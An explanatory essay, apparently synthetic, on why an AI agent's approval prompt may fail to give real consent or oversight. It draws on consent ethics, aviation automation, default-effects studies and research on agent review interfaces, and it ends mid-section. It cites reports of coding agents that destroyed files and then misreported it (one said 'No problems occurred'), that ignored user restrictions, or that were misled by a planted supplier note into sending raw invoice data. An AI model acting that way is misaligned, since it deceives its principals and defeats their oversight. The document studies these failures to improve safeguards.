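# When an AI agent's request for approval does not amount to meaningful consent

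## What an approval request does and what consent requires

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, spending money, deleting files or running code. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person whether to proceed. An approval request is any message in which an agent or its software asks a person to allow, confirm or accept an action, and an approval is the answer that lets the action go ahead.

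Software can easily record an approval, but the record alone does not establish consent or oversight, and people usually want one or both. A person consents by knowingly and freely permitting something that would otherwise be off limits. Oversight is a person's actual ability to notice a wrong action and to stop, change or undo it.

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an agent to cut the cloud storage bill by Friday. The agent works out that deleting old backups would lower the bill, but its software requires it to get the owner's approval first. The owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

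### How an agent acts and where it pauses

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models. The model produces text, which can include structured calls to tools, and other software carries out those calls. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, each tool has a name, a description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. In the firm's case, the model receives the owner's instruction and a list of tools, and outputs a call such as "delete backup" with a folder name as the input. The agent's software then runs the call, refuses it, or pauses and shows it to the owner. The storage account is unchanged until the call runs. The result goes back to the model, which selects the next step.

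Designers decide when an agent stops to ask for approval. Feng and colleagues point out that even a highly capable agent can act with little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before every action. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a human always be able to deny tool calls and that software show a call's inputs before sending it, but it doesn't require any particular way of involving the user.

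Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is one example. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A sample prompt that Anthropic published contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four possible answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of that form; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; and no. Claude Code also applies standing permissions, which are rules set in advance that allow, forbid or require asking about a class of actions. It checks the forbidding rules first, then the asking rules, then the allowing rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow permission cannot override a broad ban. The software enforces these rules regardless of what instructions the model has read.

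Other systems require approval for different actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents read logs and edit files in the user's project directories without asking, but need confirmation to submit a workflow or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The platform restricts those writes because an agent could otherwise edit its own configuration and change what it has to ask about. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what its Codex agent can access, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. Codex always requires approval for a tool call if the tool is labeled destructive. The Model Context Protocol requires software to distrust such labels unless they come from a trusted server, and a deletion tool whose maker left the label off would not trigger this particular check.

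An agent's technical access is also a poor guide to what the principal wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what the user intended it to do. The firm's agent may hold a password that opens every folder in the account because the owner had no password with narrower access to give it.

In many sessions, no person sees the approval request. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place, although users can write rules that still force a prompt. Codex sends requests to the user by default but can route eligible ones to a reviewing agent. An automated reviewer can catch errors, but its approval is not the owner's consent. An owner who knowingly chose this arrangement consented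 to it, but whether that consent covers deleting these backups depends on the scope of that choice.

### Permitting, catching and answering for an act

People expect a single approval to permit an act, catch mistakes and settle who is responsible for the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person had to prevent unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential acts. Agents' approval prompts combine these roles and blur the line between user and overseer. For example, a user who wants an agent to lower a bill by Friday must also judge whether the agent's work is safe.

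Whether an approval permits an act depends on who gives it and under what conditions. If the owner understands that nobody can restore the backups and agrees anyway, the agent has permission, even if the firm needs one of them in March. Making the software wait for a click does not settle whether the agent has permission. In *The Axiom of Consent*, a paper on coordination among many agents, Farzulla (2026) treats vetoes, default rules and resource permissions as evidence of who controls an outcome, but denies that any of them alone is evidence of consent.

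How well a person catches mistakes depends on whether they stop the bad requests and let the good ones through, and that depends heavily on what they can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that approving a plan, confirming a transaction and inspecting a finished product each expose different information, so someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level input. For example, an owner who agrees to "delete backups older than a year" cannot notice that the agent's tool call names the wrong folder.

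Agents also stop to clarify what a person wants, which fits neither job. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) lists clarification of intent as a reason to involve a person, alongside human authority and contextual judgement. The answer to a clarifying question, such as whether the owner would accept slower storage at a lower price, changes the task. The question does not ask anyone to permit a step, so the answer should not later be treated as permission.

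Responsibility is the hardest of the three to determine. In medicine, *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) holds that a person who authorises an act takes responsibility for it and transfers to someone else the authority to carry it out. The two parties then generally share responsibility for the consequences, or the authoriser bears all of it, provided the other party acts without negligence. An AI agent cannot answer for negligence as a surgeon can, so its share falls on the principal or on the companies behind the model, the tools and the surrounding software. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, identifies this allocation as an open problem because one workflow may combine components from many parties.

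According to OpenAI, when an organisation turns on event logging in Codex, the log records whether each tool call was approved and whether the decision came from the user or a configuration setting. This identifies the source of a decision but does not show that a person was in a position to make it. *Don't blame me* (2026) explains that moral responsibility typically requires both a causal link to the outcome and enough understanding of the situation. In its experiment, which involved a drone crash, overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The result concerns what people felt, so it cannot prove that they bore less responsibility, but it is consistent with these two requirements. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn of the same pattern at the level of organisations, where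 poor design makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

### The conditions of valid consent

The most developed account of valid consent comes from medicine and medical research. Statutes and courts have their own definitions, which vary by area of law. Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and medical research, but they accept that the underlying idea could extend to withdrawing money from an account or hiring an agent. The structure of medical consent carries over to decisions about a storage account, though some of the reasons for it, such as the special standing of the body, do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as a transaction in which one party agrees to another's action under a particular description of that action. Six conditions from this literature are relevant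 to approval requests.

The person needs information, but not every fact. Courts and ethicists have used three standards for what to disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable person would find relevant, and what this particular person would find relevant given their own aims. A reasonable owner would want to know whether deletion is permanent. This owner may also need to know that the backups include records for a spring audit.

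Understanding is a separate condition, because disclosure often fails to produce it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, research participants who have received accurate explanations still tend to overestimate a trial's benefits and downplay its risks. Someone who already understands may also need little or no disclosure. A physician can give well-informed consent to a familiar procedure without any, and a system administrator may need only a folder name to understand a request that the owner would need a paragraph to understand.

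The person must be free to refuse, and coercion is the clearest violation of that freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual philosophical definition, on which one party coerces another by threatening a serious loss if the other refuses, measured against what that person has now or ought to have. Unattractive options alone do not invalidate consent. A patient can validly consent to an unpleasant drug even if the only alternative is death. One proposal is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. On that view, the Friday deadline does not invalidate the owner's consent, because the owner set it, but the agent could invalidate that consent by withholding unrelated work until the owner agreed.

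Consent is also specific, since a person consents to an act as it is described to them. Someone who agrees to "delete the 2023 backups" has not agreed to "delete files", even if the same command would do both. But no description covers every detail, and some blanket consents are lawful. Since 2018, US federal regulations have let people who donate blood in a trial authorise its use in future research without being asked each time. Bioethicists still usually disapprove of a general consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate.

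A person must express consent through an outward act. A signature counts, and so does holding out an arm to a nurse with a needle, because both parties share a convention about what the act means. Private acquiescence does not meet the medical requirement for consent.

Finally, the person must be able to withdraw consent. Participants may leave a clinical trial at any point, and some rights of withdrawal may be impossible to waive. Withdrawing a software agent's permission after it has irreversibly deleted files achieves nothing, so the system needs a way to stop partway or a period in which the firm can recover the files.

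Medical lists of consent requirements usually also include competence, the ability to make the decision in question, which is used to determine whose consent to seek. In a firm, the closest equivalent is this employee's authority to decide about these files.

Few acts require all of these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the need for robust consent rises with an intervention's risk and impact and with how much it depends on contested values. Clinics, for example, draw blood without forms or lengthy disclosures. By the same reasoning, an agent can list the files in a folder without formality, but permanently deleting the only copies of a firm's files warrants the full set of conditions.

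### Authorisation and rule-following

Faden and Beauchamp argue that people routinely confuse two meanings of "informed consent". The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a patient intentionally authorises a professional to act, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders has assented, but has not used their own authority to give permission.

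The second meaning is effective consent, an authorisation that satisfies an institution's rules regardless of what the person understood or intended. Hospitals and legislatures need such rules because they can check for a signature far more easily than they can check whether someone understood what they signed.

Autonomous authorisation and legally effective consent can each exist without the other. In one of Faden and Beauchamp's cases, nineteen-year-old Carol donates a kidney to her twin sister after long reflection and detailed discussion with the transplant team. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent is not effective because the local age of consent for surgery is twenty-one. Conversely, a North Carolina statute treated a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

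A click on an approval request is a pure case of effective consent. If the firm's policy requires an administrator's approval for deletions, any administrator's click satisfies it, even if that person mistook the message for a software update. Faden and Beauchamp propose judging such rules by the standard of autonomous authorisation, rather than abandoning them. Other things being equal, one set of rules is better than another if it yields more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them on formal grounds, and accepts fewer consents that were not autonomous. An approval system can therefore fail by accepting clicks that are not autonomous authorisations, and also by making a well-informed owner answer pointless questions.

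*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) challenges the view that valid consent must be an autonomous authorisation. On the fair-transaction account, consent can be valid when the requester has treated the person fairly and given them a real opportunity to decide. If an owner approves a clear and complete request without reading it, the agent may well have valid permission on this account, even though Faden and Beauchamp's account would not count the approval as an autonomous authorisation. The two accounts agree when the request itself is flawed. A misleading message gives the owner neither understanding nor a fair opportunity to decide, so a designer can reject it without choosing between the accounts.

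### Consent without oversight, and oversight without consent

Oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems, has its own conditions. Gaube and colleagues define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and measure its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say the overseer needs the causal power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to choose a course and follow it through, and the intention to reduce risk. A stop button that does not work gives the overseer no such causal power, because it only appears to offer an option.

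Several of these overlap with the conditions of consent. Both lists include knowledge and a way to refuse that works, so one bad prompt can leave both unmet. The lists still differ enough that either can be met without the other.

A developer who wants a program rebuilt overnight runs the agent in a container, an isolated computing environment that holds only copies, and turns off all approval prompts. Claude Code has a mode for this, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments. The developer understands the risk and freely accepts it, so the agent has consent for what it does in the container, even though nobody will review any of its steps. The same is possible in medicine, where a patient can autonomously authorise a physician to make all treatment decisions.

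Real waivers are often less clear-cut. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found users who switched off all prompts because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. They accepted the risk knowingly, but the tool's design pressured them into it. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a principal can oversee an agent without reviewing each step, by setting rules, values and escalation conditions before it starts, then inspecting the results and revising the rules. They hold that the principal remains answerable for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because the principal had an earlier chance to take precautions.

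In the opposite case, the person approving is careful but lacks authority. The firm's technician opens the list of backups, checks whether each file exists elsewhere, removes one that is the only copy, and approves deleting the rest. This is an excellent way to catch errors, but some of the remaining backups belong to a client, and under the contract only the client can decide to delete them. Being careful does not give the technician the right to permit their deletion. Jenkins and colleagues accordingly list authority to act as a requirement, along with knowledge and the power to intervene.

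### Six versions of one request

The firm's agent could present its proposal to the owner in many ways. The owner's account may show the same approved deletion for each of the following versions.

- The message asks only "Tidy up old files?"
- "Yes" comes preselected, and refusing takes the owner through three screens.
- The message announces that the deletion will begin in ten minutes unless the owner objects.
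- The agent asks for permission when half the backups are already gone.
- The request is accurate and complete, and it is the forty-first that the owner has received that afternoon.
- The agent asks nothing new and relies on the "clean up" that the owner approved last week.

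## Requests that do not show what is being approved

The firm's owner cannot tell from the message "Tidy up old files?" which folder the agent means or whether it would compress, move or delete the files. The wording is also too vague for anyone to work out later whether the agent stayed within what the owner approved.

Suppose the owner's original instruction was "Cut the storage bill by Friday, but keep everything we need for the spring audit." On Tuesday the agent sorted the account and moved last year's ledgers into a folder named old-backups. On Wednesday it proposes to delete that folder. The owner needs to know five things:

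- the exact action, which is the permanent deletion of old-backups
- its effect, meaning which files will disappear and how far the bill will fall
- whether anyone can restore the files afterwards
- what the owner ruled out earlier, which here is deleting audit records
- how earlier steps bear on this one, since the ledgers are in the folder only because the agent put them there

A prompt that displays only the command to delete old-backups covers the exact action and leaves out the rest.

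### Commands in place of effects

When a coding agent asks to run a command, the reviewer usually has to work out what the command will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to change the word "hello" to "replaced" in one file. The approval prompt showed a shell script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the substitution and then searched the file for both words. The prompt did not show the resulting edit, which changed one line.

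A short command can hide more than a long one if it runs code stored in a file. Approving a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains, and reading the command more carefully would not reveal that code.

The same paper analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged, deleted or leaked files or had flaws that could let them do so. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issue pages. The paper classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. Reports often had several causes. The user's review, or the lack of one, contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, about 11% of the total, the user received a prompt that did not show what the command would do.

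People post about failures they notice and find worth describing, so this share does not measure how often prompts mislead users in ordinary work. It may also understate the problem, because users in some of the 80 unprompted cases may have given up on prompts that were not worth reading.

A user also can't tell from a command alone whether its effects can be undone, because the command to delete a file is the same whether or not other copies exist. Among the reports where the researchers could establish what happened to the files, 40% involved permanent loss, 29% involved damage that took substantial effort to repair, and 31% involved damage that was easy to repair.

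Practitioners' reading habits do not make up for this. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 31.8% said they check which file is named. Someone with any of these habits would still approve the deletion of old-backups, because neither the command nor the folder name looks unusual. Respondents did care about consequences, as 69.2% were less willing to permit deletions than other actions. The study recommends that tools make it clearer whether an action can be reversed.

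One way to show a command's effects is to run it first and hold back the results. YoloFS, a filesystem built by the team that did the file-damage analysis, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and lists every file added, modified, deleted or renamed. The team tested it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a deployment script that copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. Without YoloFS, Codex asked permission to run such commands outside its sandbox, but its prompts showed only the command and not the damage, so the team did not count these requests as protection. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but the user could still reject them. The test projects had at most 41 lines of code, so missing files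 were easier to notice than in a real project.

Holding back results works for changes to files but not for reading a password or sending an email, because nobody can reverse a disclosure. For a sensitive file, YoloFS asks before the agent reads it and names the file instead of the command. Before approving an email or a payment, the user needs an accurate description of its effect.

### The agent's account in place of a record

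A plain-English summary written by the agent would be easier to read than a shell script, but it would repeat any mistake the agent had made about its own work. In 68% of the file-damage reports where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of events. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw a smaller version of this when people used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent operates a web browser. One participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two.

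Users often doubt agents' accounts of their own actions. In the practitioner survey, 62.6% of 115 respondents expressed such doubt, and one interviewee described approving an action and getting a different one. But a reviewer who doubts the agent's account and has nothing else to consult cannot check it.

The user's restrictions can also disappear. Agents failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 file-damage reports. In 38, the model ignored the instruction. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the text available to the model because the software had condensed a long session to save space. An agent that no longer has the instruction "keep everything we need for the spring audit" cannot repeat it in its request, so the software has to store it somewhere else.

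### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Even an accurate description of the next step may not show the user what they are approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. A supplier's note misleads the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file named report.csv, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user allowed the email tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file would break the user's restriction only because the agent had copied raw invoice rows into it.

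Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, around four principles. It restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction, "summary totals only", so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it. It ties the review to the exact action by showing the tool, file and recipient from the software's own record. It states the combined consequence in one place, which here is that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. Finally, it keeps every claim checkable by linking that statement to the logged events behind it and marking any gaps in the evidence. The screen leaves the reviewer to compare the consequence with the restriction and decide, without labeling the email a violation.

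The record comes from a monitor that logs the agent's actual tool calls rather than relying on the agent's description of them. The monitor also tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads files *z₁* to *zₖ* and then writes a new file *z*, the recorded ancestry *L(z)* includes *L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)*, the combined ancestry of the inputs. The monitor includes every input's ancestry, even if the agent copied nothing from that input, so that a sensitive source cannot drop out unnoticed.

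To test the screen, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restriction. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step workflow. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total, with 120 on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones for each interface.

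| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| The description and the exact tool inputs | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| The inputs, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
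| The same facts, arranged as a Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

When reviewers saw only the short description, which resembles many current prompts, they approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description.

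The evidence that the ledger's format itself reduces unsafe approvals is weaker. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). The ledger probably helps, but the data are compatible with no benefit. The evidence that it saves time compared with the log, about 5 seconds per decision, is stronger.

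However, reviewers with the ledger took twice as long as those with the short description, reported a heavier workload and refused more legitimate requests. Half of the requests in the study were unsafe, which made the extra refusals look minor compared with the unsafe actions stopped. If only one request in a hundred were unsafe and reviewers behaved as they did in the study, replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about 31 more unsafe actions per 10,000 requests and block about 580 more legitimate ones, or roughly 19 for each unsafe action stopped. That trade is reasonable if the unsafe action would destroy a firm's records, but poor if it would rename a file. Reviewers who rarely see unsafe requests may also develop approval fatigue and stop looking for them.

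The ledger did not help with violations that ran through several intermediate files. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a long chain, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

Participants also saw only correct consequence statements, whereas a real system has to work out the consequences itself. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations. It flagged 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps, but 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing. When the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it flagged 30 of 80, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 in 120. Generic warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for checking actions against the restriction the user stated.

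The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents built on small models, blocking cut the number of runs with a completed violation from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each. Each agent completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. Hossain and colleagues recommend letting software block the violations it can identify and sending uncertain cases to people, along with a statement of what evidence is missing.

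### Pilots who consented without noticing the conflict

Aviation researchers studied the same problem decades before AI agents. Under "management by consent", a cockpit system may not act until the pilot explicitly agrees. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred this arrangement, mostly because it left them in control. But 78.2% of them had at some point been surprised by what the automation did.

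*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) examined whether pilots could make informed decisions about what the automation proposed. In the study, 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, called clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot ought to catch. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. For example, it might tell the pilot to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation carries it out by doing more than the pilot expects, less, or something different.

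Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so allowed actions they should have stopped. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) gives an example of automation doing more than expected. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete all the altitude limits programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway usually means an approach from another direction, which would make the old limits useless. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to respect those limits. Pilots often do not notice the deletion.

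Olson and Sarter attribute the misses to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the instruments that should confirm what they expect. A pilot who changes the runway checks the runway and has no reason to look at the altitude limits. Similarly, after approving a deletion to save money, the firm's owner will check the bill and not think to look for the ledgers.

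Pilots can miss an error even when the information needed to detect it is available. *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, a doctoral dissertation (Olson, 1999), describes a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing that information still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Olson also found that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to missed conflicts.

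Most people who use AI agents are under less pressure than a pilot in flight, but pilots train for years on systems with fixed functions, while an agent may take different steps each time. Olson's remedy applies to both. The system should show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, and should draw attention to the information that matters. An approval request should therefore put the unexpected effect first. "This will also delete 38 ledger files" is more useful to the owner than a complete list of 1,240 files with the ledgers somewhere in the middle.

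### Clearer explanations and false confidence

If reviewers miss things because prompts give too little detail, designers could show them every step the agent took and its reason for each. Hossain and colleagues' study supports this up to a point, since results improved when reviewers saw the full log instead of the short description. The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues show where this approach stops working.

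All three studies used Magentic-UI, and each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants worked with the system's existing trace, a list of the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. They found it long and repetitive and missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts at this task produced a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

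The second study compared three summaries of completed tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary and linked evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between designs, but participants' explanations are consistent with it. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out steps incorrectly, and a display that emphasises the plan encourages people to assume the steps were done correctly.

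For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Confidence rose most when participants accepted a wrong answer, from an average of 3.6 on a seven-point scale with the old display to 4.8 with the new one. The size of that increase is very uncertain because there were so few participants, but there is no sign that the clearer display made people more cautious when they were wrong.

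The content of the checklist may explain part of this. The researchers prepared it from the agent's own trace, so any requirement the trace wrongly recorded as met was shown with a green tick. One participant said the system seemed completely confident in its ticks. By contrast, Hossain and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy better with the ledger than with the log. The ledger uses an independent record and gives no verdict, which could explain the difference, but the two studies also used different tasks, and nobody has compared the displays directly. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong consequence statement could mislead reviewers in the same way, and they call for an experiment that shows people deliberately wrong statements.

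Reviewers can also check an agent's work without checking the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Extra explanation helps when it directs the reviewer to that evidence. In the aquarium task, one line stating that the agent had guessed the child's price would have helped the reviewer more than a full account of how it searched the website.

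### The owner's request, rewritten

For any action with serious consequences, an approval request should show the action's effects, whether anyone can undo them, and any relevant restriction the user has set. This information should come from a record that the agent cannot edit. If any of it is missing from the record, the request should show that.

Under that rule, "Tidy up old files?" becomes:

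> On Monday, you told the agent to "cut the storage bill by Friday, but keep everything we need for the spring audit." The agent proposes to permanently delete the folder old-backups, which will lower the storage bill by about $90 a month. This will delete 38 ledger files from last year, which the agent moved into the folder on Tuesday, and 1,202 other files. The storage provider cannot restore these files, and it is not known whether copies of the ledgers exist outside this account.

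The software copies the instruction from the owner's stored message, the folder name from the pending tool call, and the history of the ledgers from the log of file movements. The owner can open the list of ledgers and check it. The software does not state in the approval request that the deletion would break the instruction, because only the owner knows whether the audit needs those ledgers.

The approval should cover only what the owner saw. If the agent moves another file into old-backups after the owner answers, the software should stop the deletion and ask again.

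## Defaults, option lists and the effort of refusing

An accurate request can still push the owner towards one answer. The message might name the folder, mention the ledgers and warn that nobody can restore them, but have "Yes" already selected. Pressing Enter then approves the deletion, while refusing requires going through three more screens. The preselected answer and the extra screens are part of the request's choice architecture, which is how the options are presented and ordered, and how easy each one is to choose. A default is the option already selected for a person, or what happens if they do nothing.

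*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why people tend to stay with a default. Keeping it takes less effort than comparing the options and switching. People also read it as a recommendation from whoever designed the choice, so it affects them less if they distrust the designer. Finally, they treat the default as something they already have, so switching feels like a loss, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. The owner may feel that refusing gives up a saving of $90 a month if "Yes" is preselected, but may think first of the files if "No" is preselected.

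### Organ donors and pension savers

The best-known evidence on defaults comes from a 2003 study of organ donation by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group read that residents were not donors unless they chose to be, another read that residents were donors unless they declined, and a third had to choose with no default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) reports that 42% agreed to donate when the default was not to, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when they had to choose. Switching took one mouse click, so physical effort explains little of the gap.

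Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. The rate of registered donors was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent, according to *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021), but those countries counted everyone who had never objected as a donor. The difference in actual donations was far smaller. After adjusting for factors such as religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under presumed consent and 14.1 under explicit consent. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum, 2020) also concludes that presumed consent raises donation and transplant rates, but as one factor among many.

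Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a default with real money at stake. Until April 1998, employees of a large US health care and insurance company had to sign up to join its retirement savings plan and choose how much to contribute. From then on, the company enrolled new employees automatically at 3% of pay, invested in a money market fund, unless they opted out. Among employees with 3 to 15 months of service, 37% of the earlier hires participated, compared with 86% of those enrolled automatically. Later papers often quote about 50% for the earlier hires, but that figure dates from a year later. The company had also abolished a one-year waiting period, but Madrian and Shea found that earlier eligibility made almost no difference to participation.

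The default also affected people who would have joined without it. Among automatically enrolled participants, 76% contributed exactly 3%, compared with roughly 10% of other participants. Madrian and Shea calculated that if automatic enrolment had only drawn in extra people, about 53% of all new employees would have contributed 3%. The actual figure was 65%. So about 12% of new employees would probably have joined anyway but at a different rate, most likely a higher one, since three-quarters of the participants who had signed up for themselves contributed 6% or more. Madrian and Shea attribute the default's effect partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice from the company.

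When an agent asks an owner to approve a deletion, it has already filled in the folder, the date and the method. An owner who is willing to delete something may accept all three without having chosen any of them.

### How many answers come from the default

Comparing the acceptance rate when "yes" is the default (*a*₁) with the rate when "no" is the default (*a*₀) gives an estimate of how many answers depended on the default. If the two groups are otherwise alike and nobody rejects an option because it is the default, then a share *a*₀ of people would accept under either default, a share 1 − *a*₁ would refuse under either, and the remaining *a*₁ − *a*₀ would go along with whichever default they got. Dividing that last share by *a*₁ gives the proportion of acceptances under the "yes" default that depended on it.

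| | Organ donation experiment | Pension plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accept when "yes" is the default | 82% | 86% |
| Accept when "no" is the default | 42% | 37% |
| Refuse under either default | 18% | 14% |
| Follow the default | 40% | 49% |
| Acceptances that depended on the default | 49% | 57% |

In both cases, about half of the people recorded as accepting would have refused if the default had been reversed. A reader cannot tell from an individual record whether that person would have refused.

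A well-chosen default can still match what people want. In the organ donation experiment, 79% agreed when they had to choose, so most of those who followed the default would probably have said yes if asked directly. But even a correct prediction that someone would agree does not replace their permission.

Automatic enrolment also made acceptance a weaker indicator of people's circumstances. Participation ranged from 13% to 68% across pay groups among the earlier hires, but only from 80% to 95% under automatic enrolment.

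Developers could run the same comparison on approval requests by randomly preselecting "Approve" for some users and "Don't approve" for others. They should do this only with actions that are easy to undo, because the test will produce some unwanted approvals. If users approved 95% of requests when "Approve" was preselected and 60% when "Don't approve" was, 35 of every 95 approvals in the first group would have depended on the preselection.

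### The dispute over nudge research

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and estimated that average outcomes under opposite defaults differed by 0.68 standard deviations (*d*). In studies of yes-or-no choices, this was a difference of about 27 percentage points. The effect varied widely. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect and two showed the reverse.

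Defaults had larger effects when they seemed to be recommended or to reflect the status quo. The effort of switching made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied it much. Governments and companies do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* compared six types of intervention and found that changes in effort had the largest average effect (*d* = 0.52).

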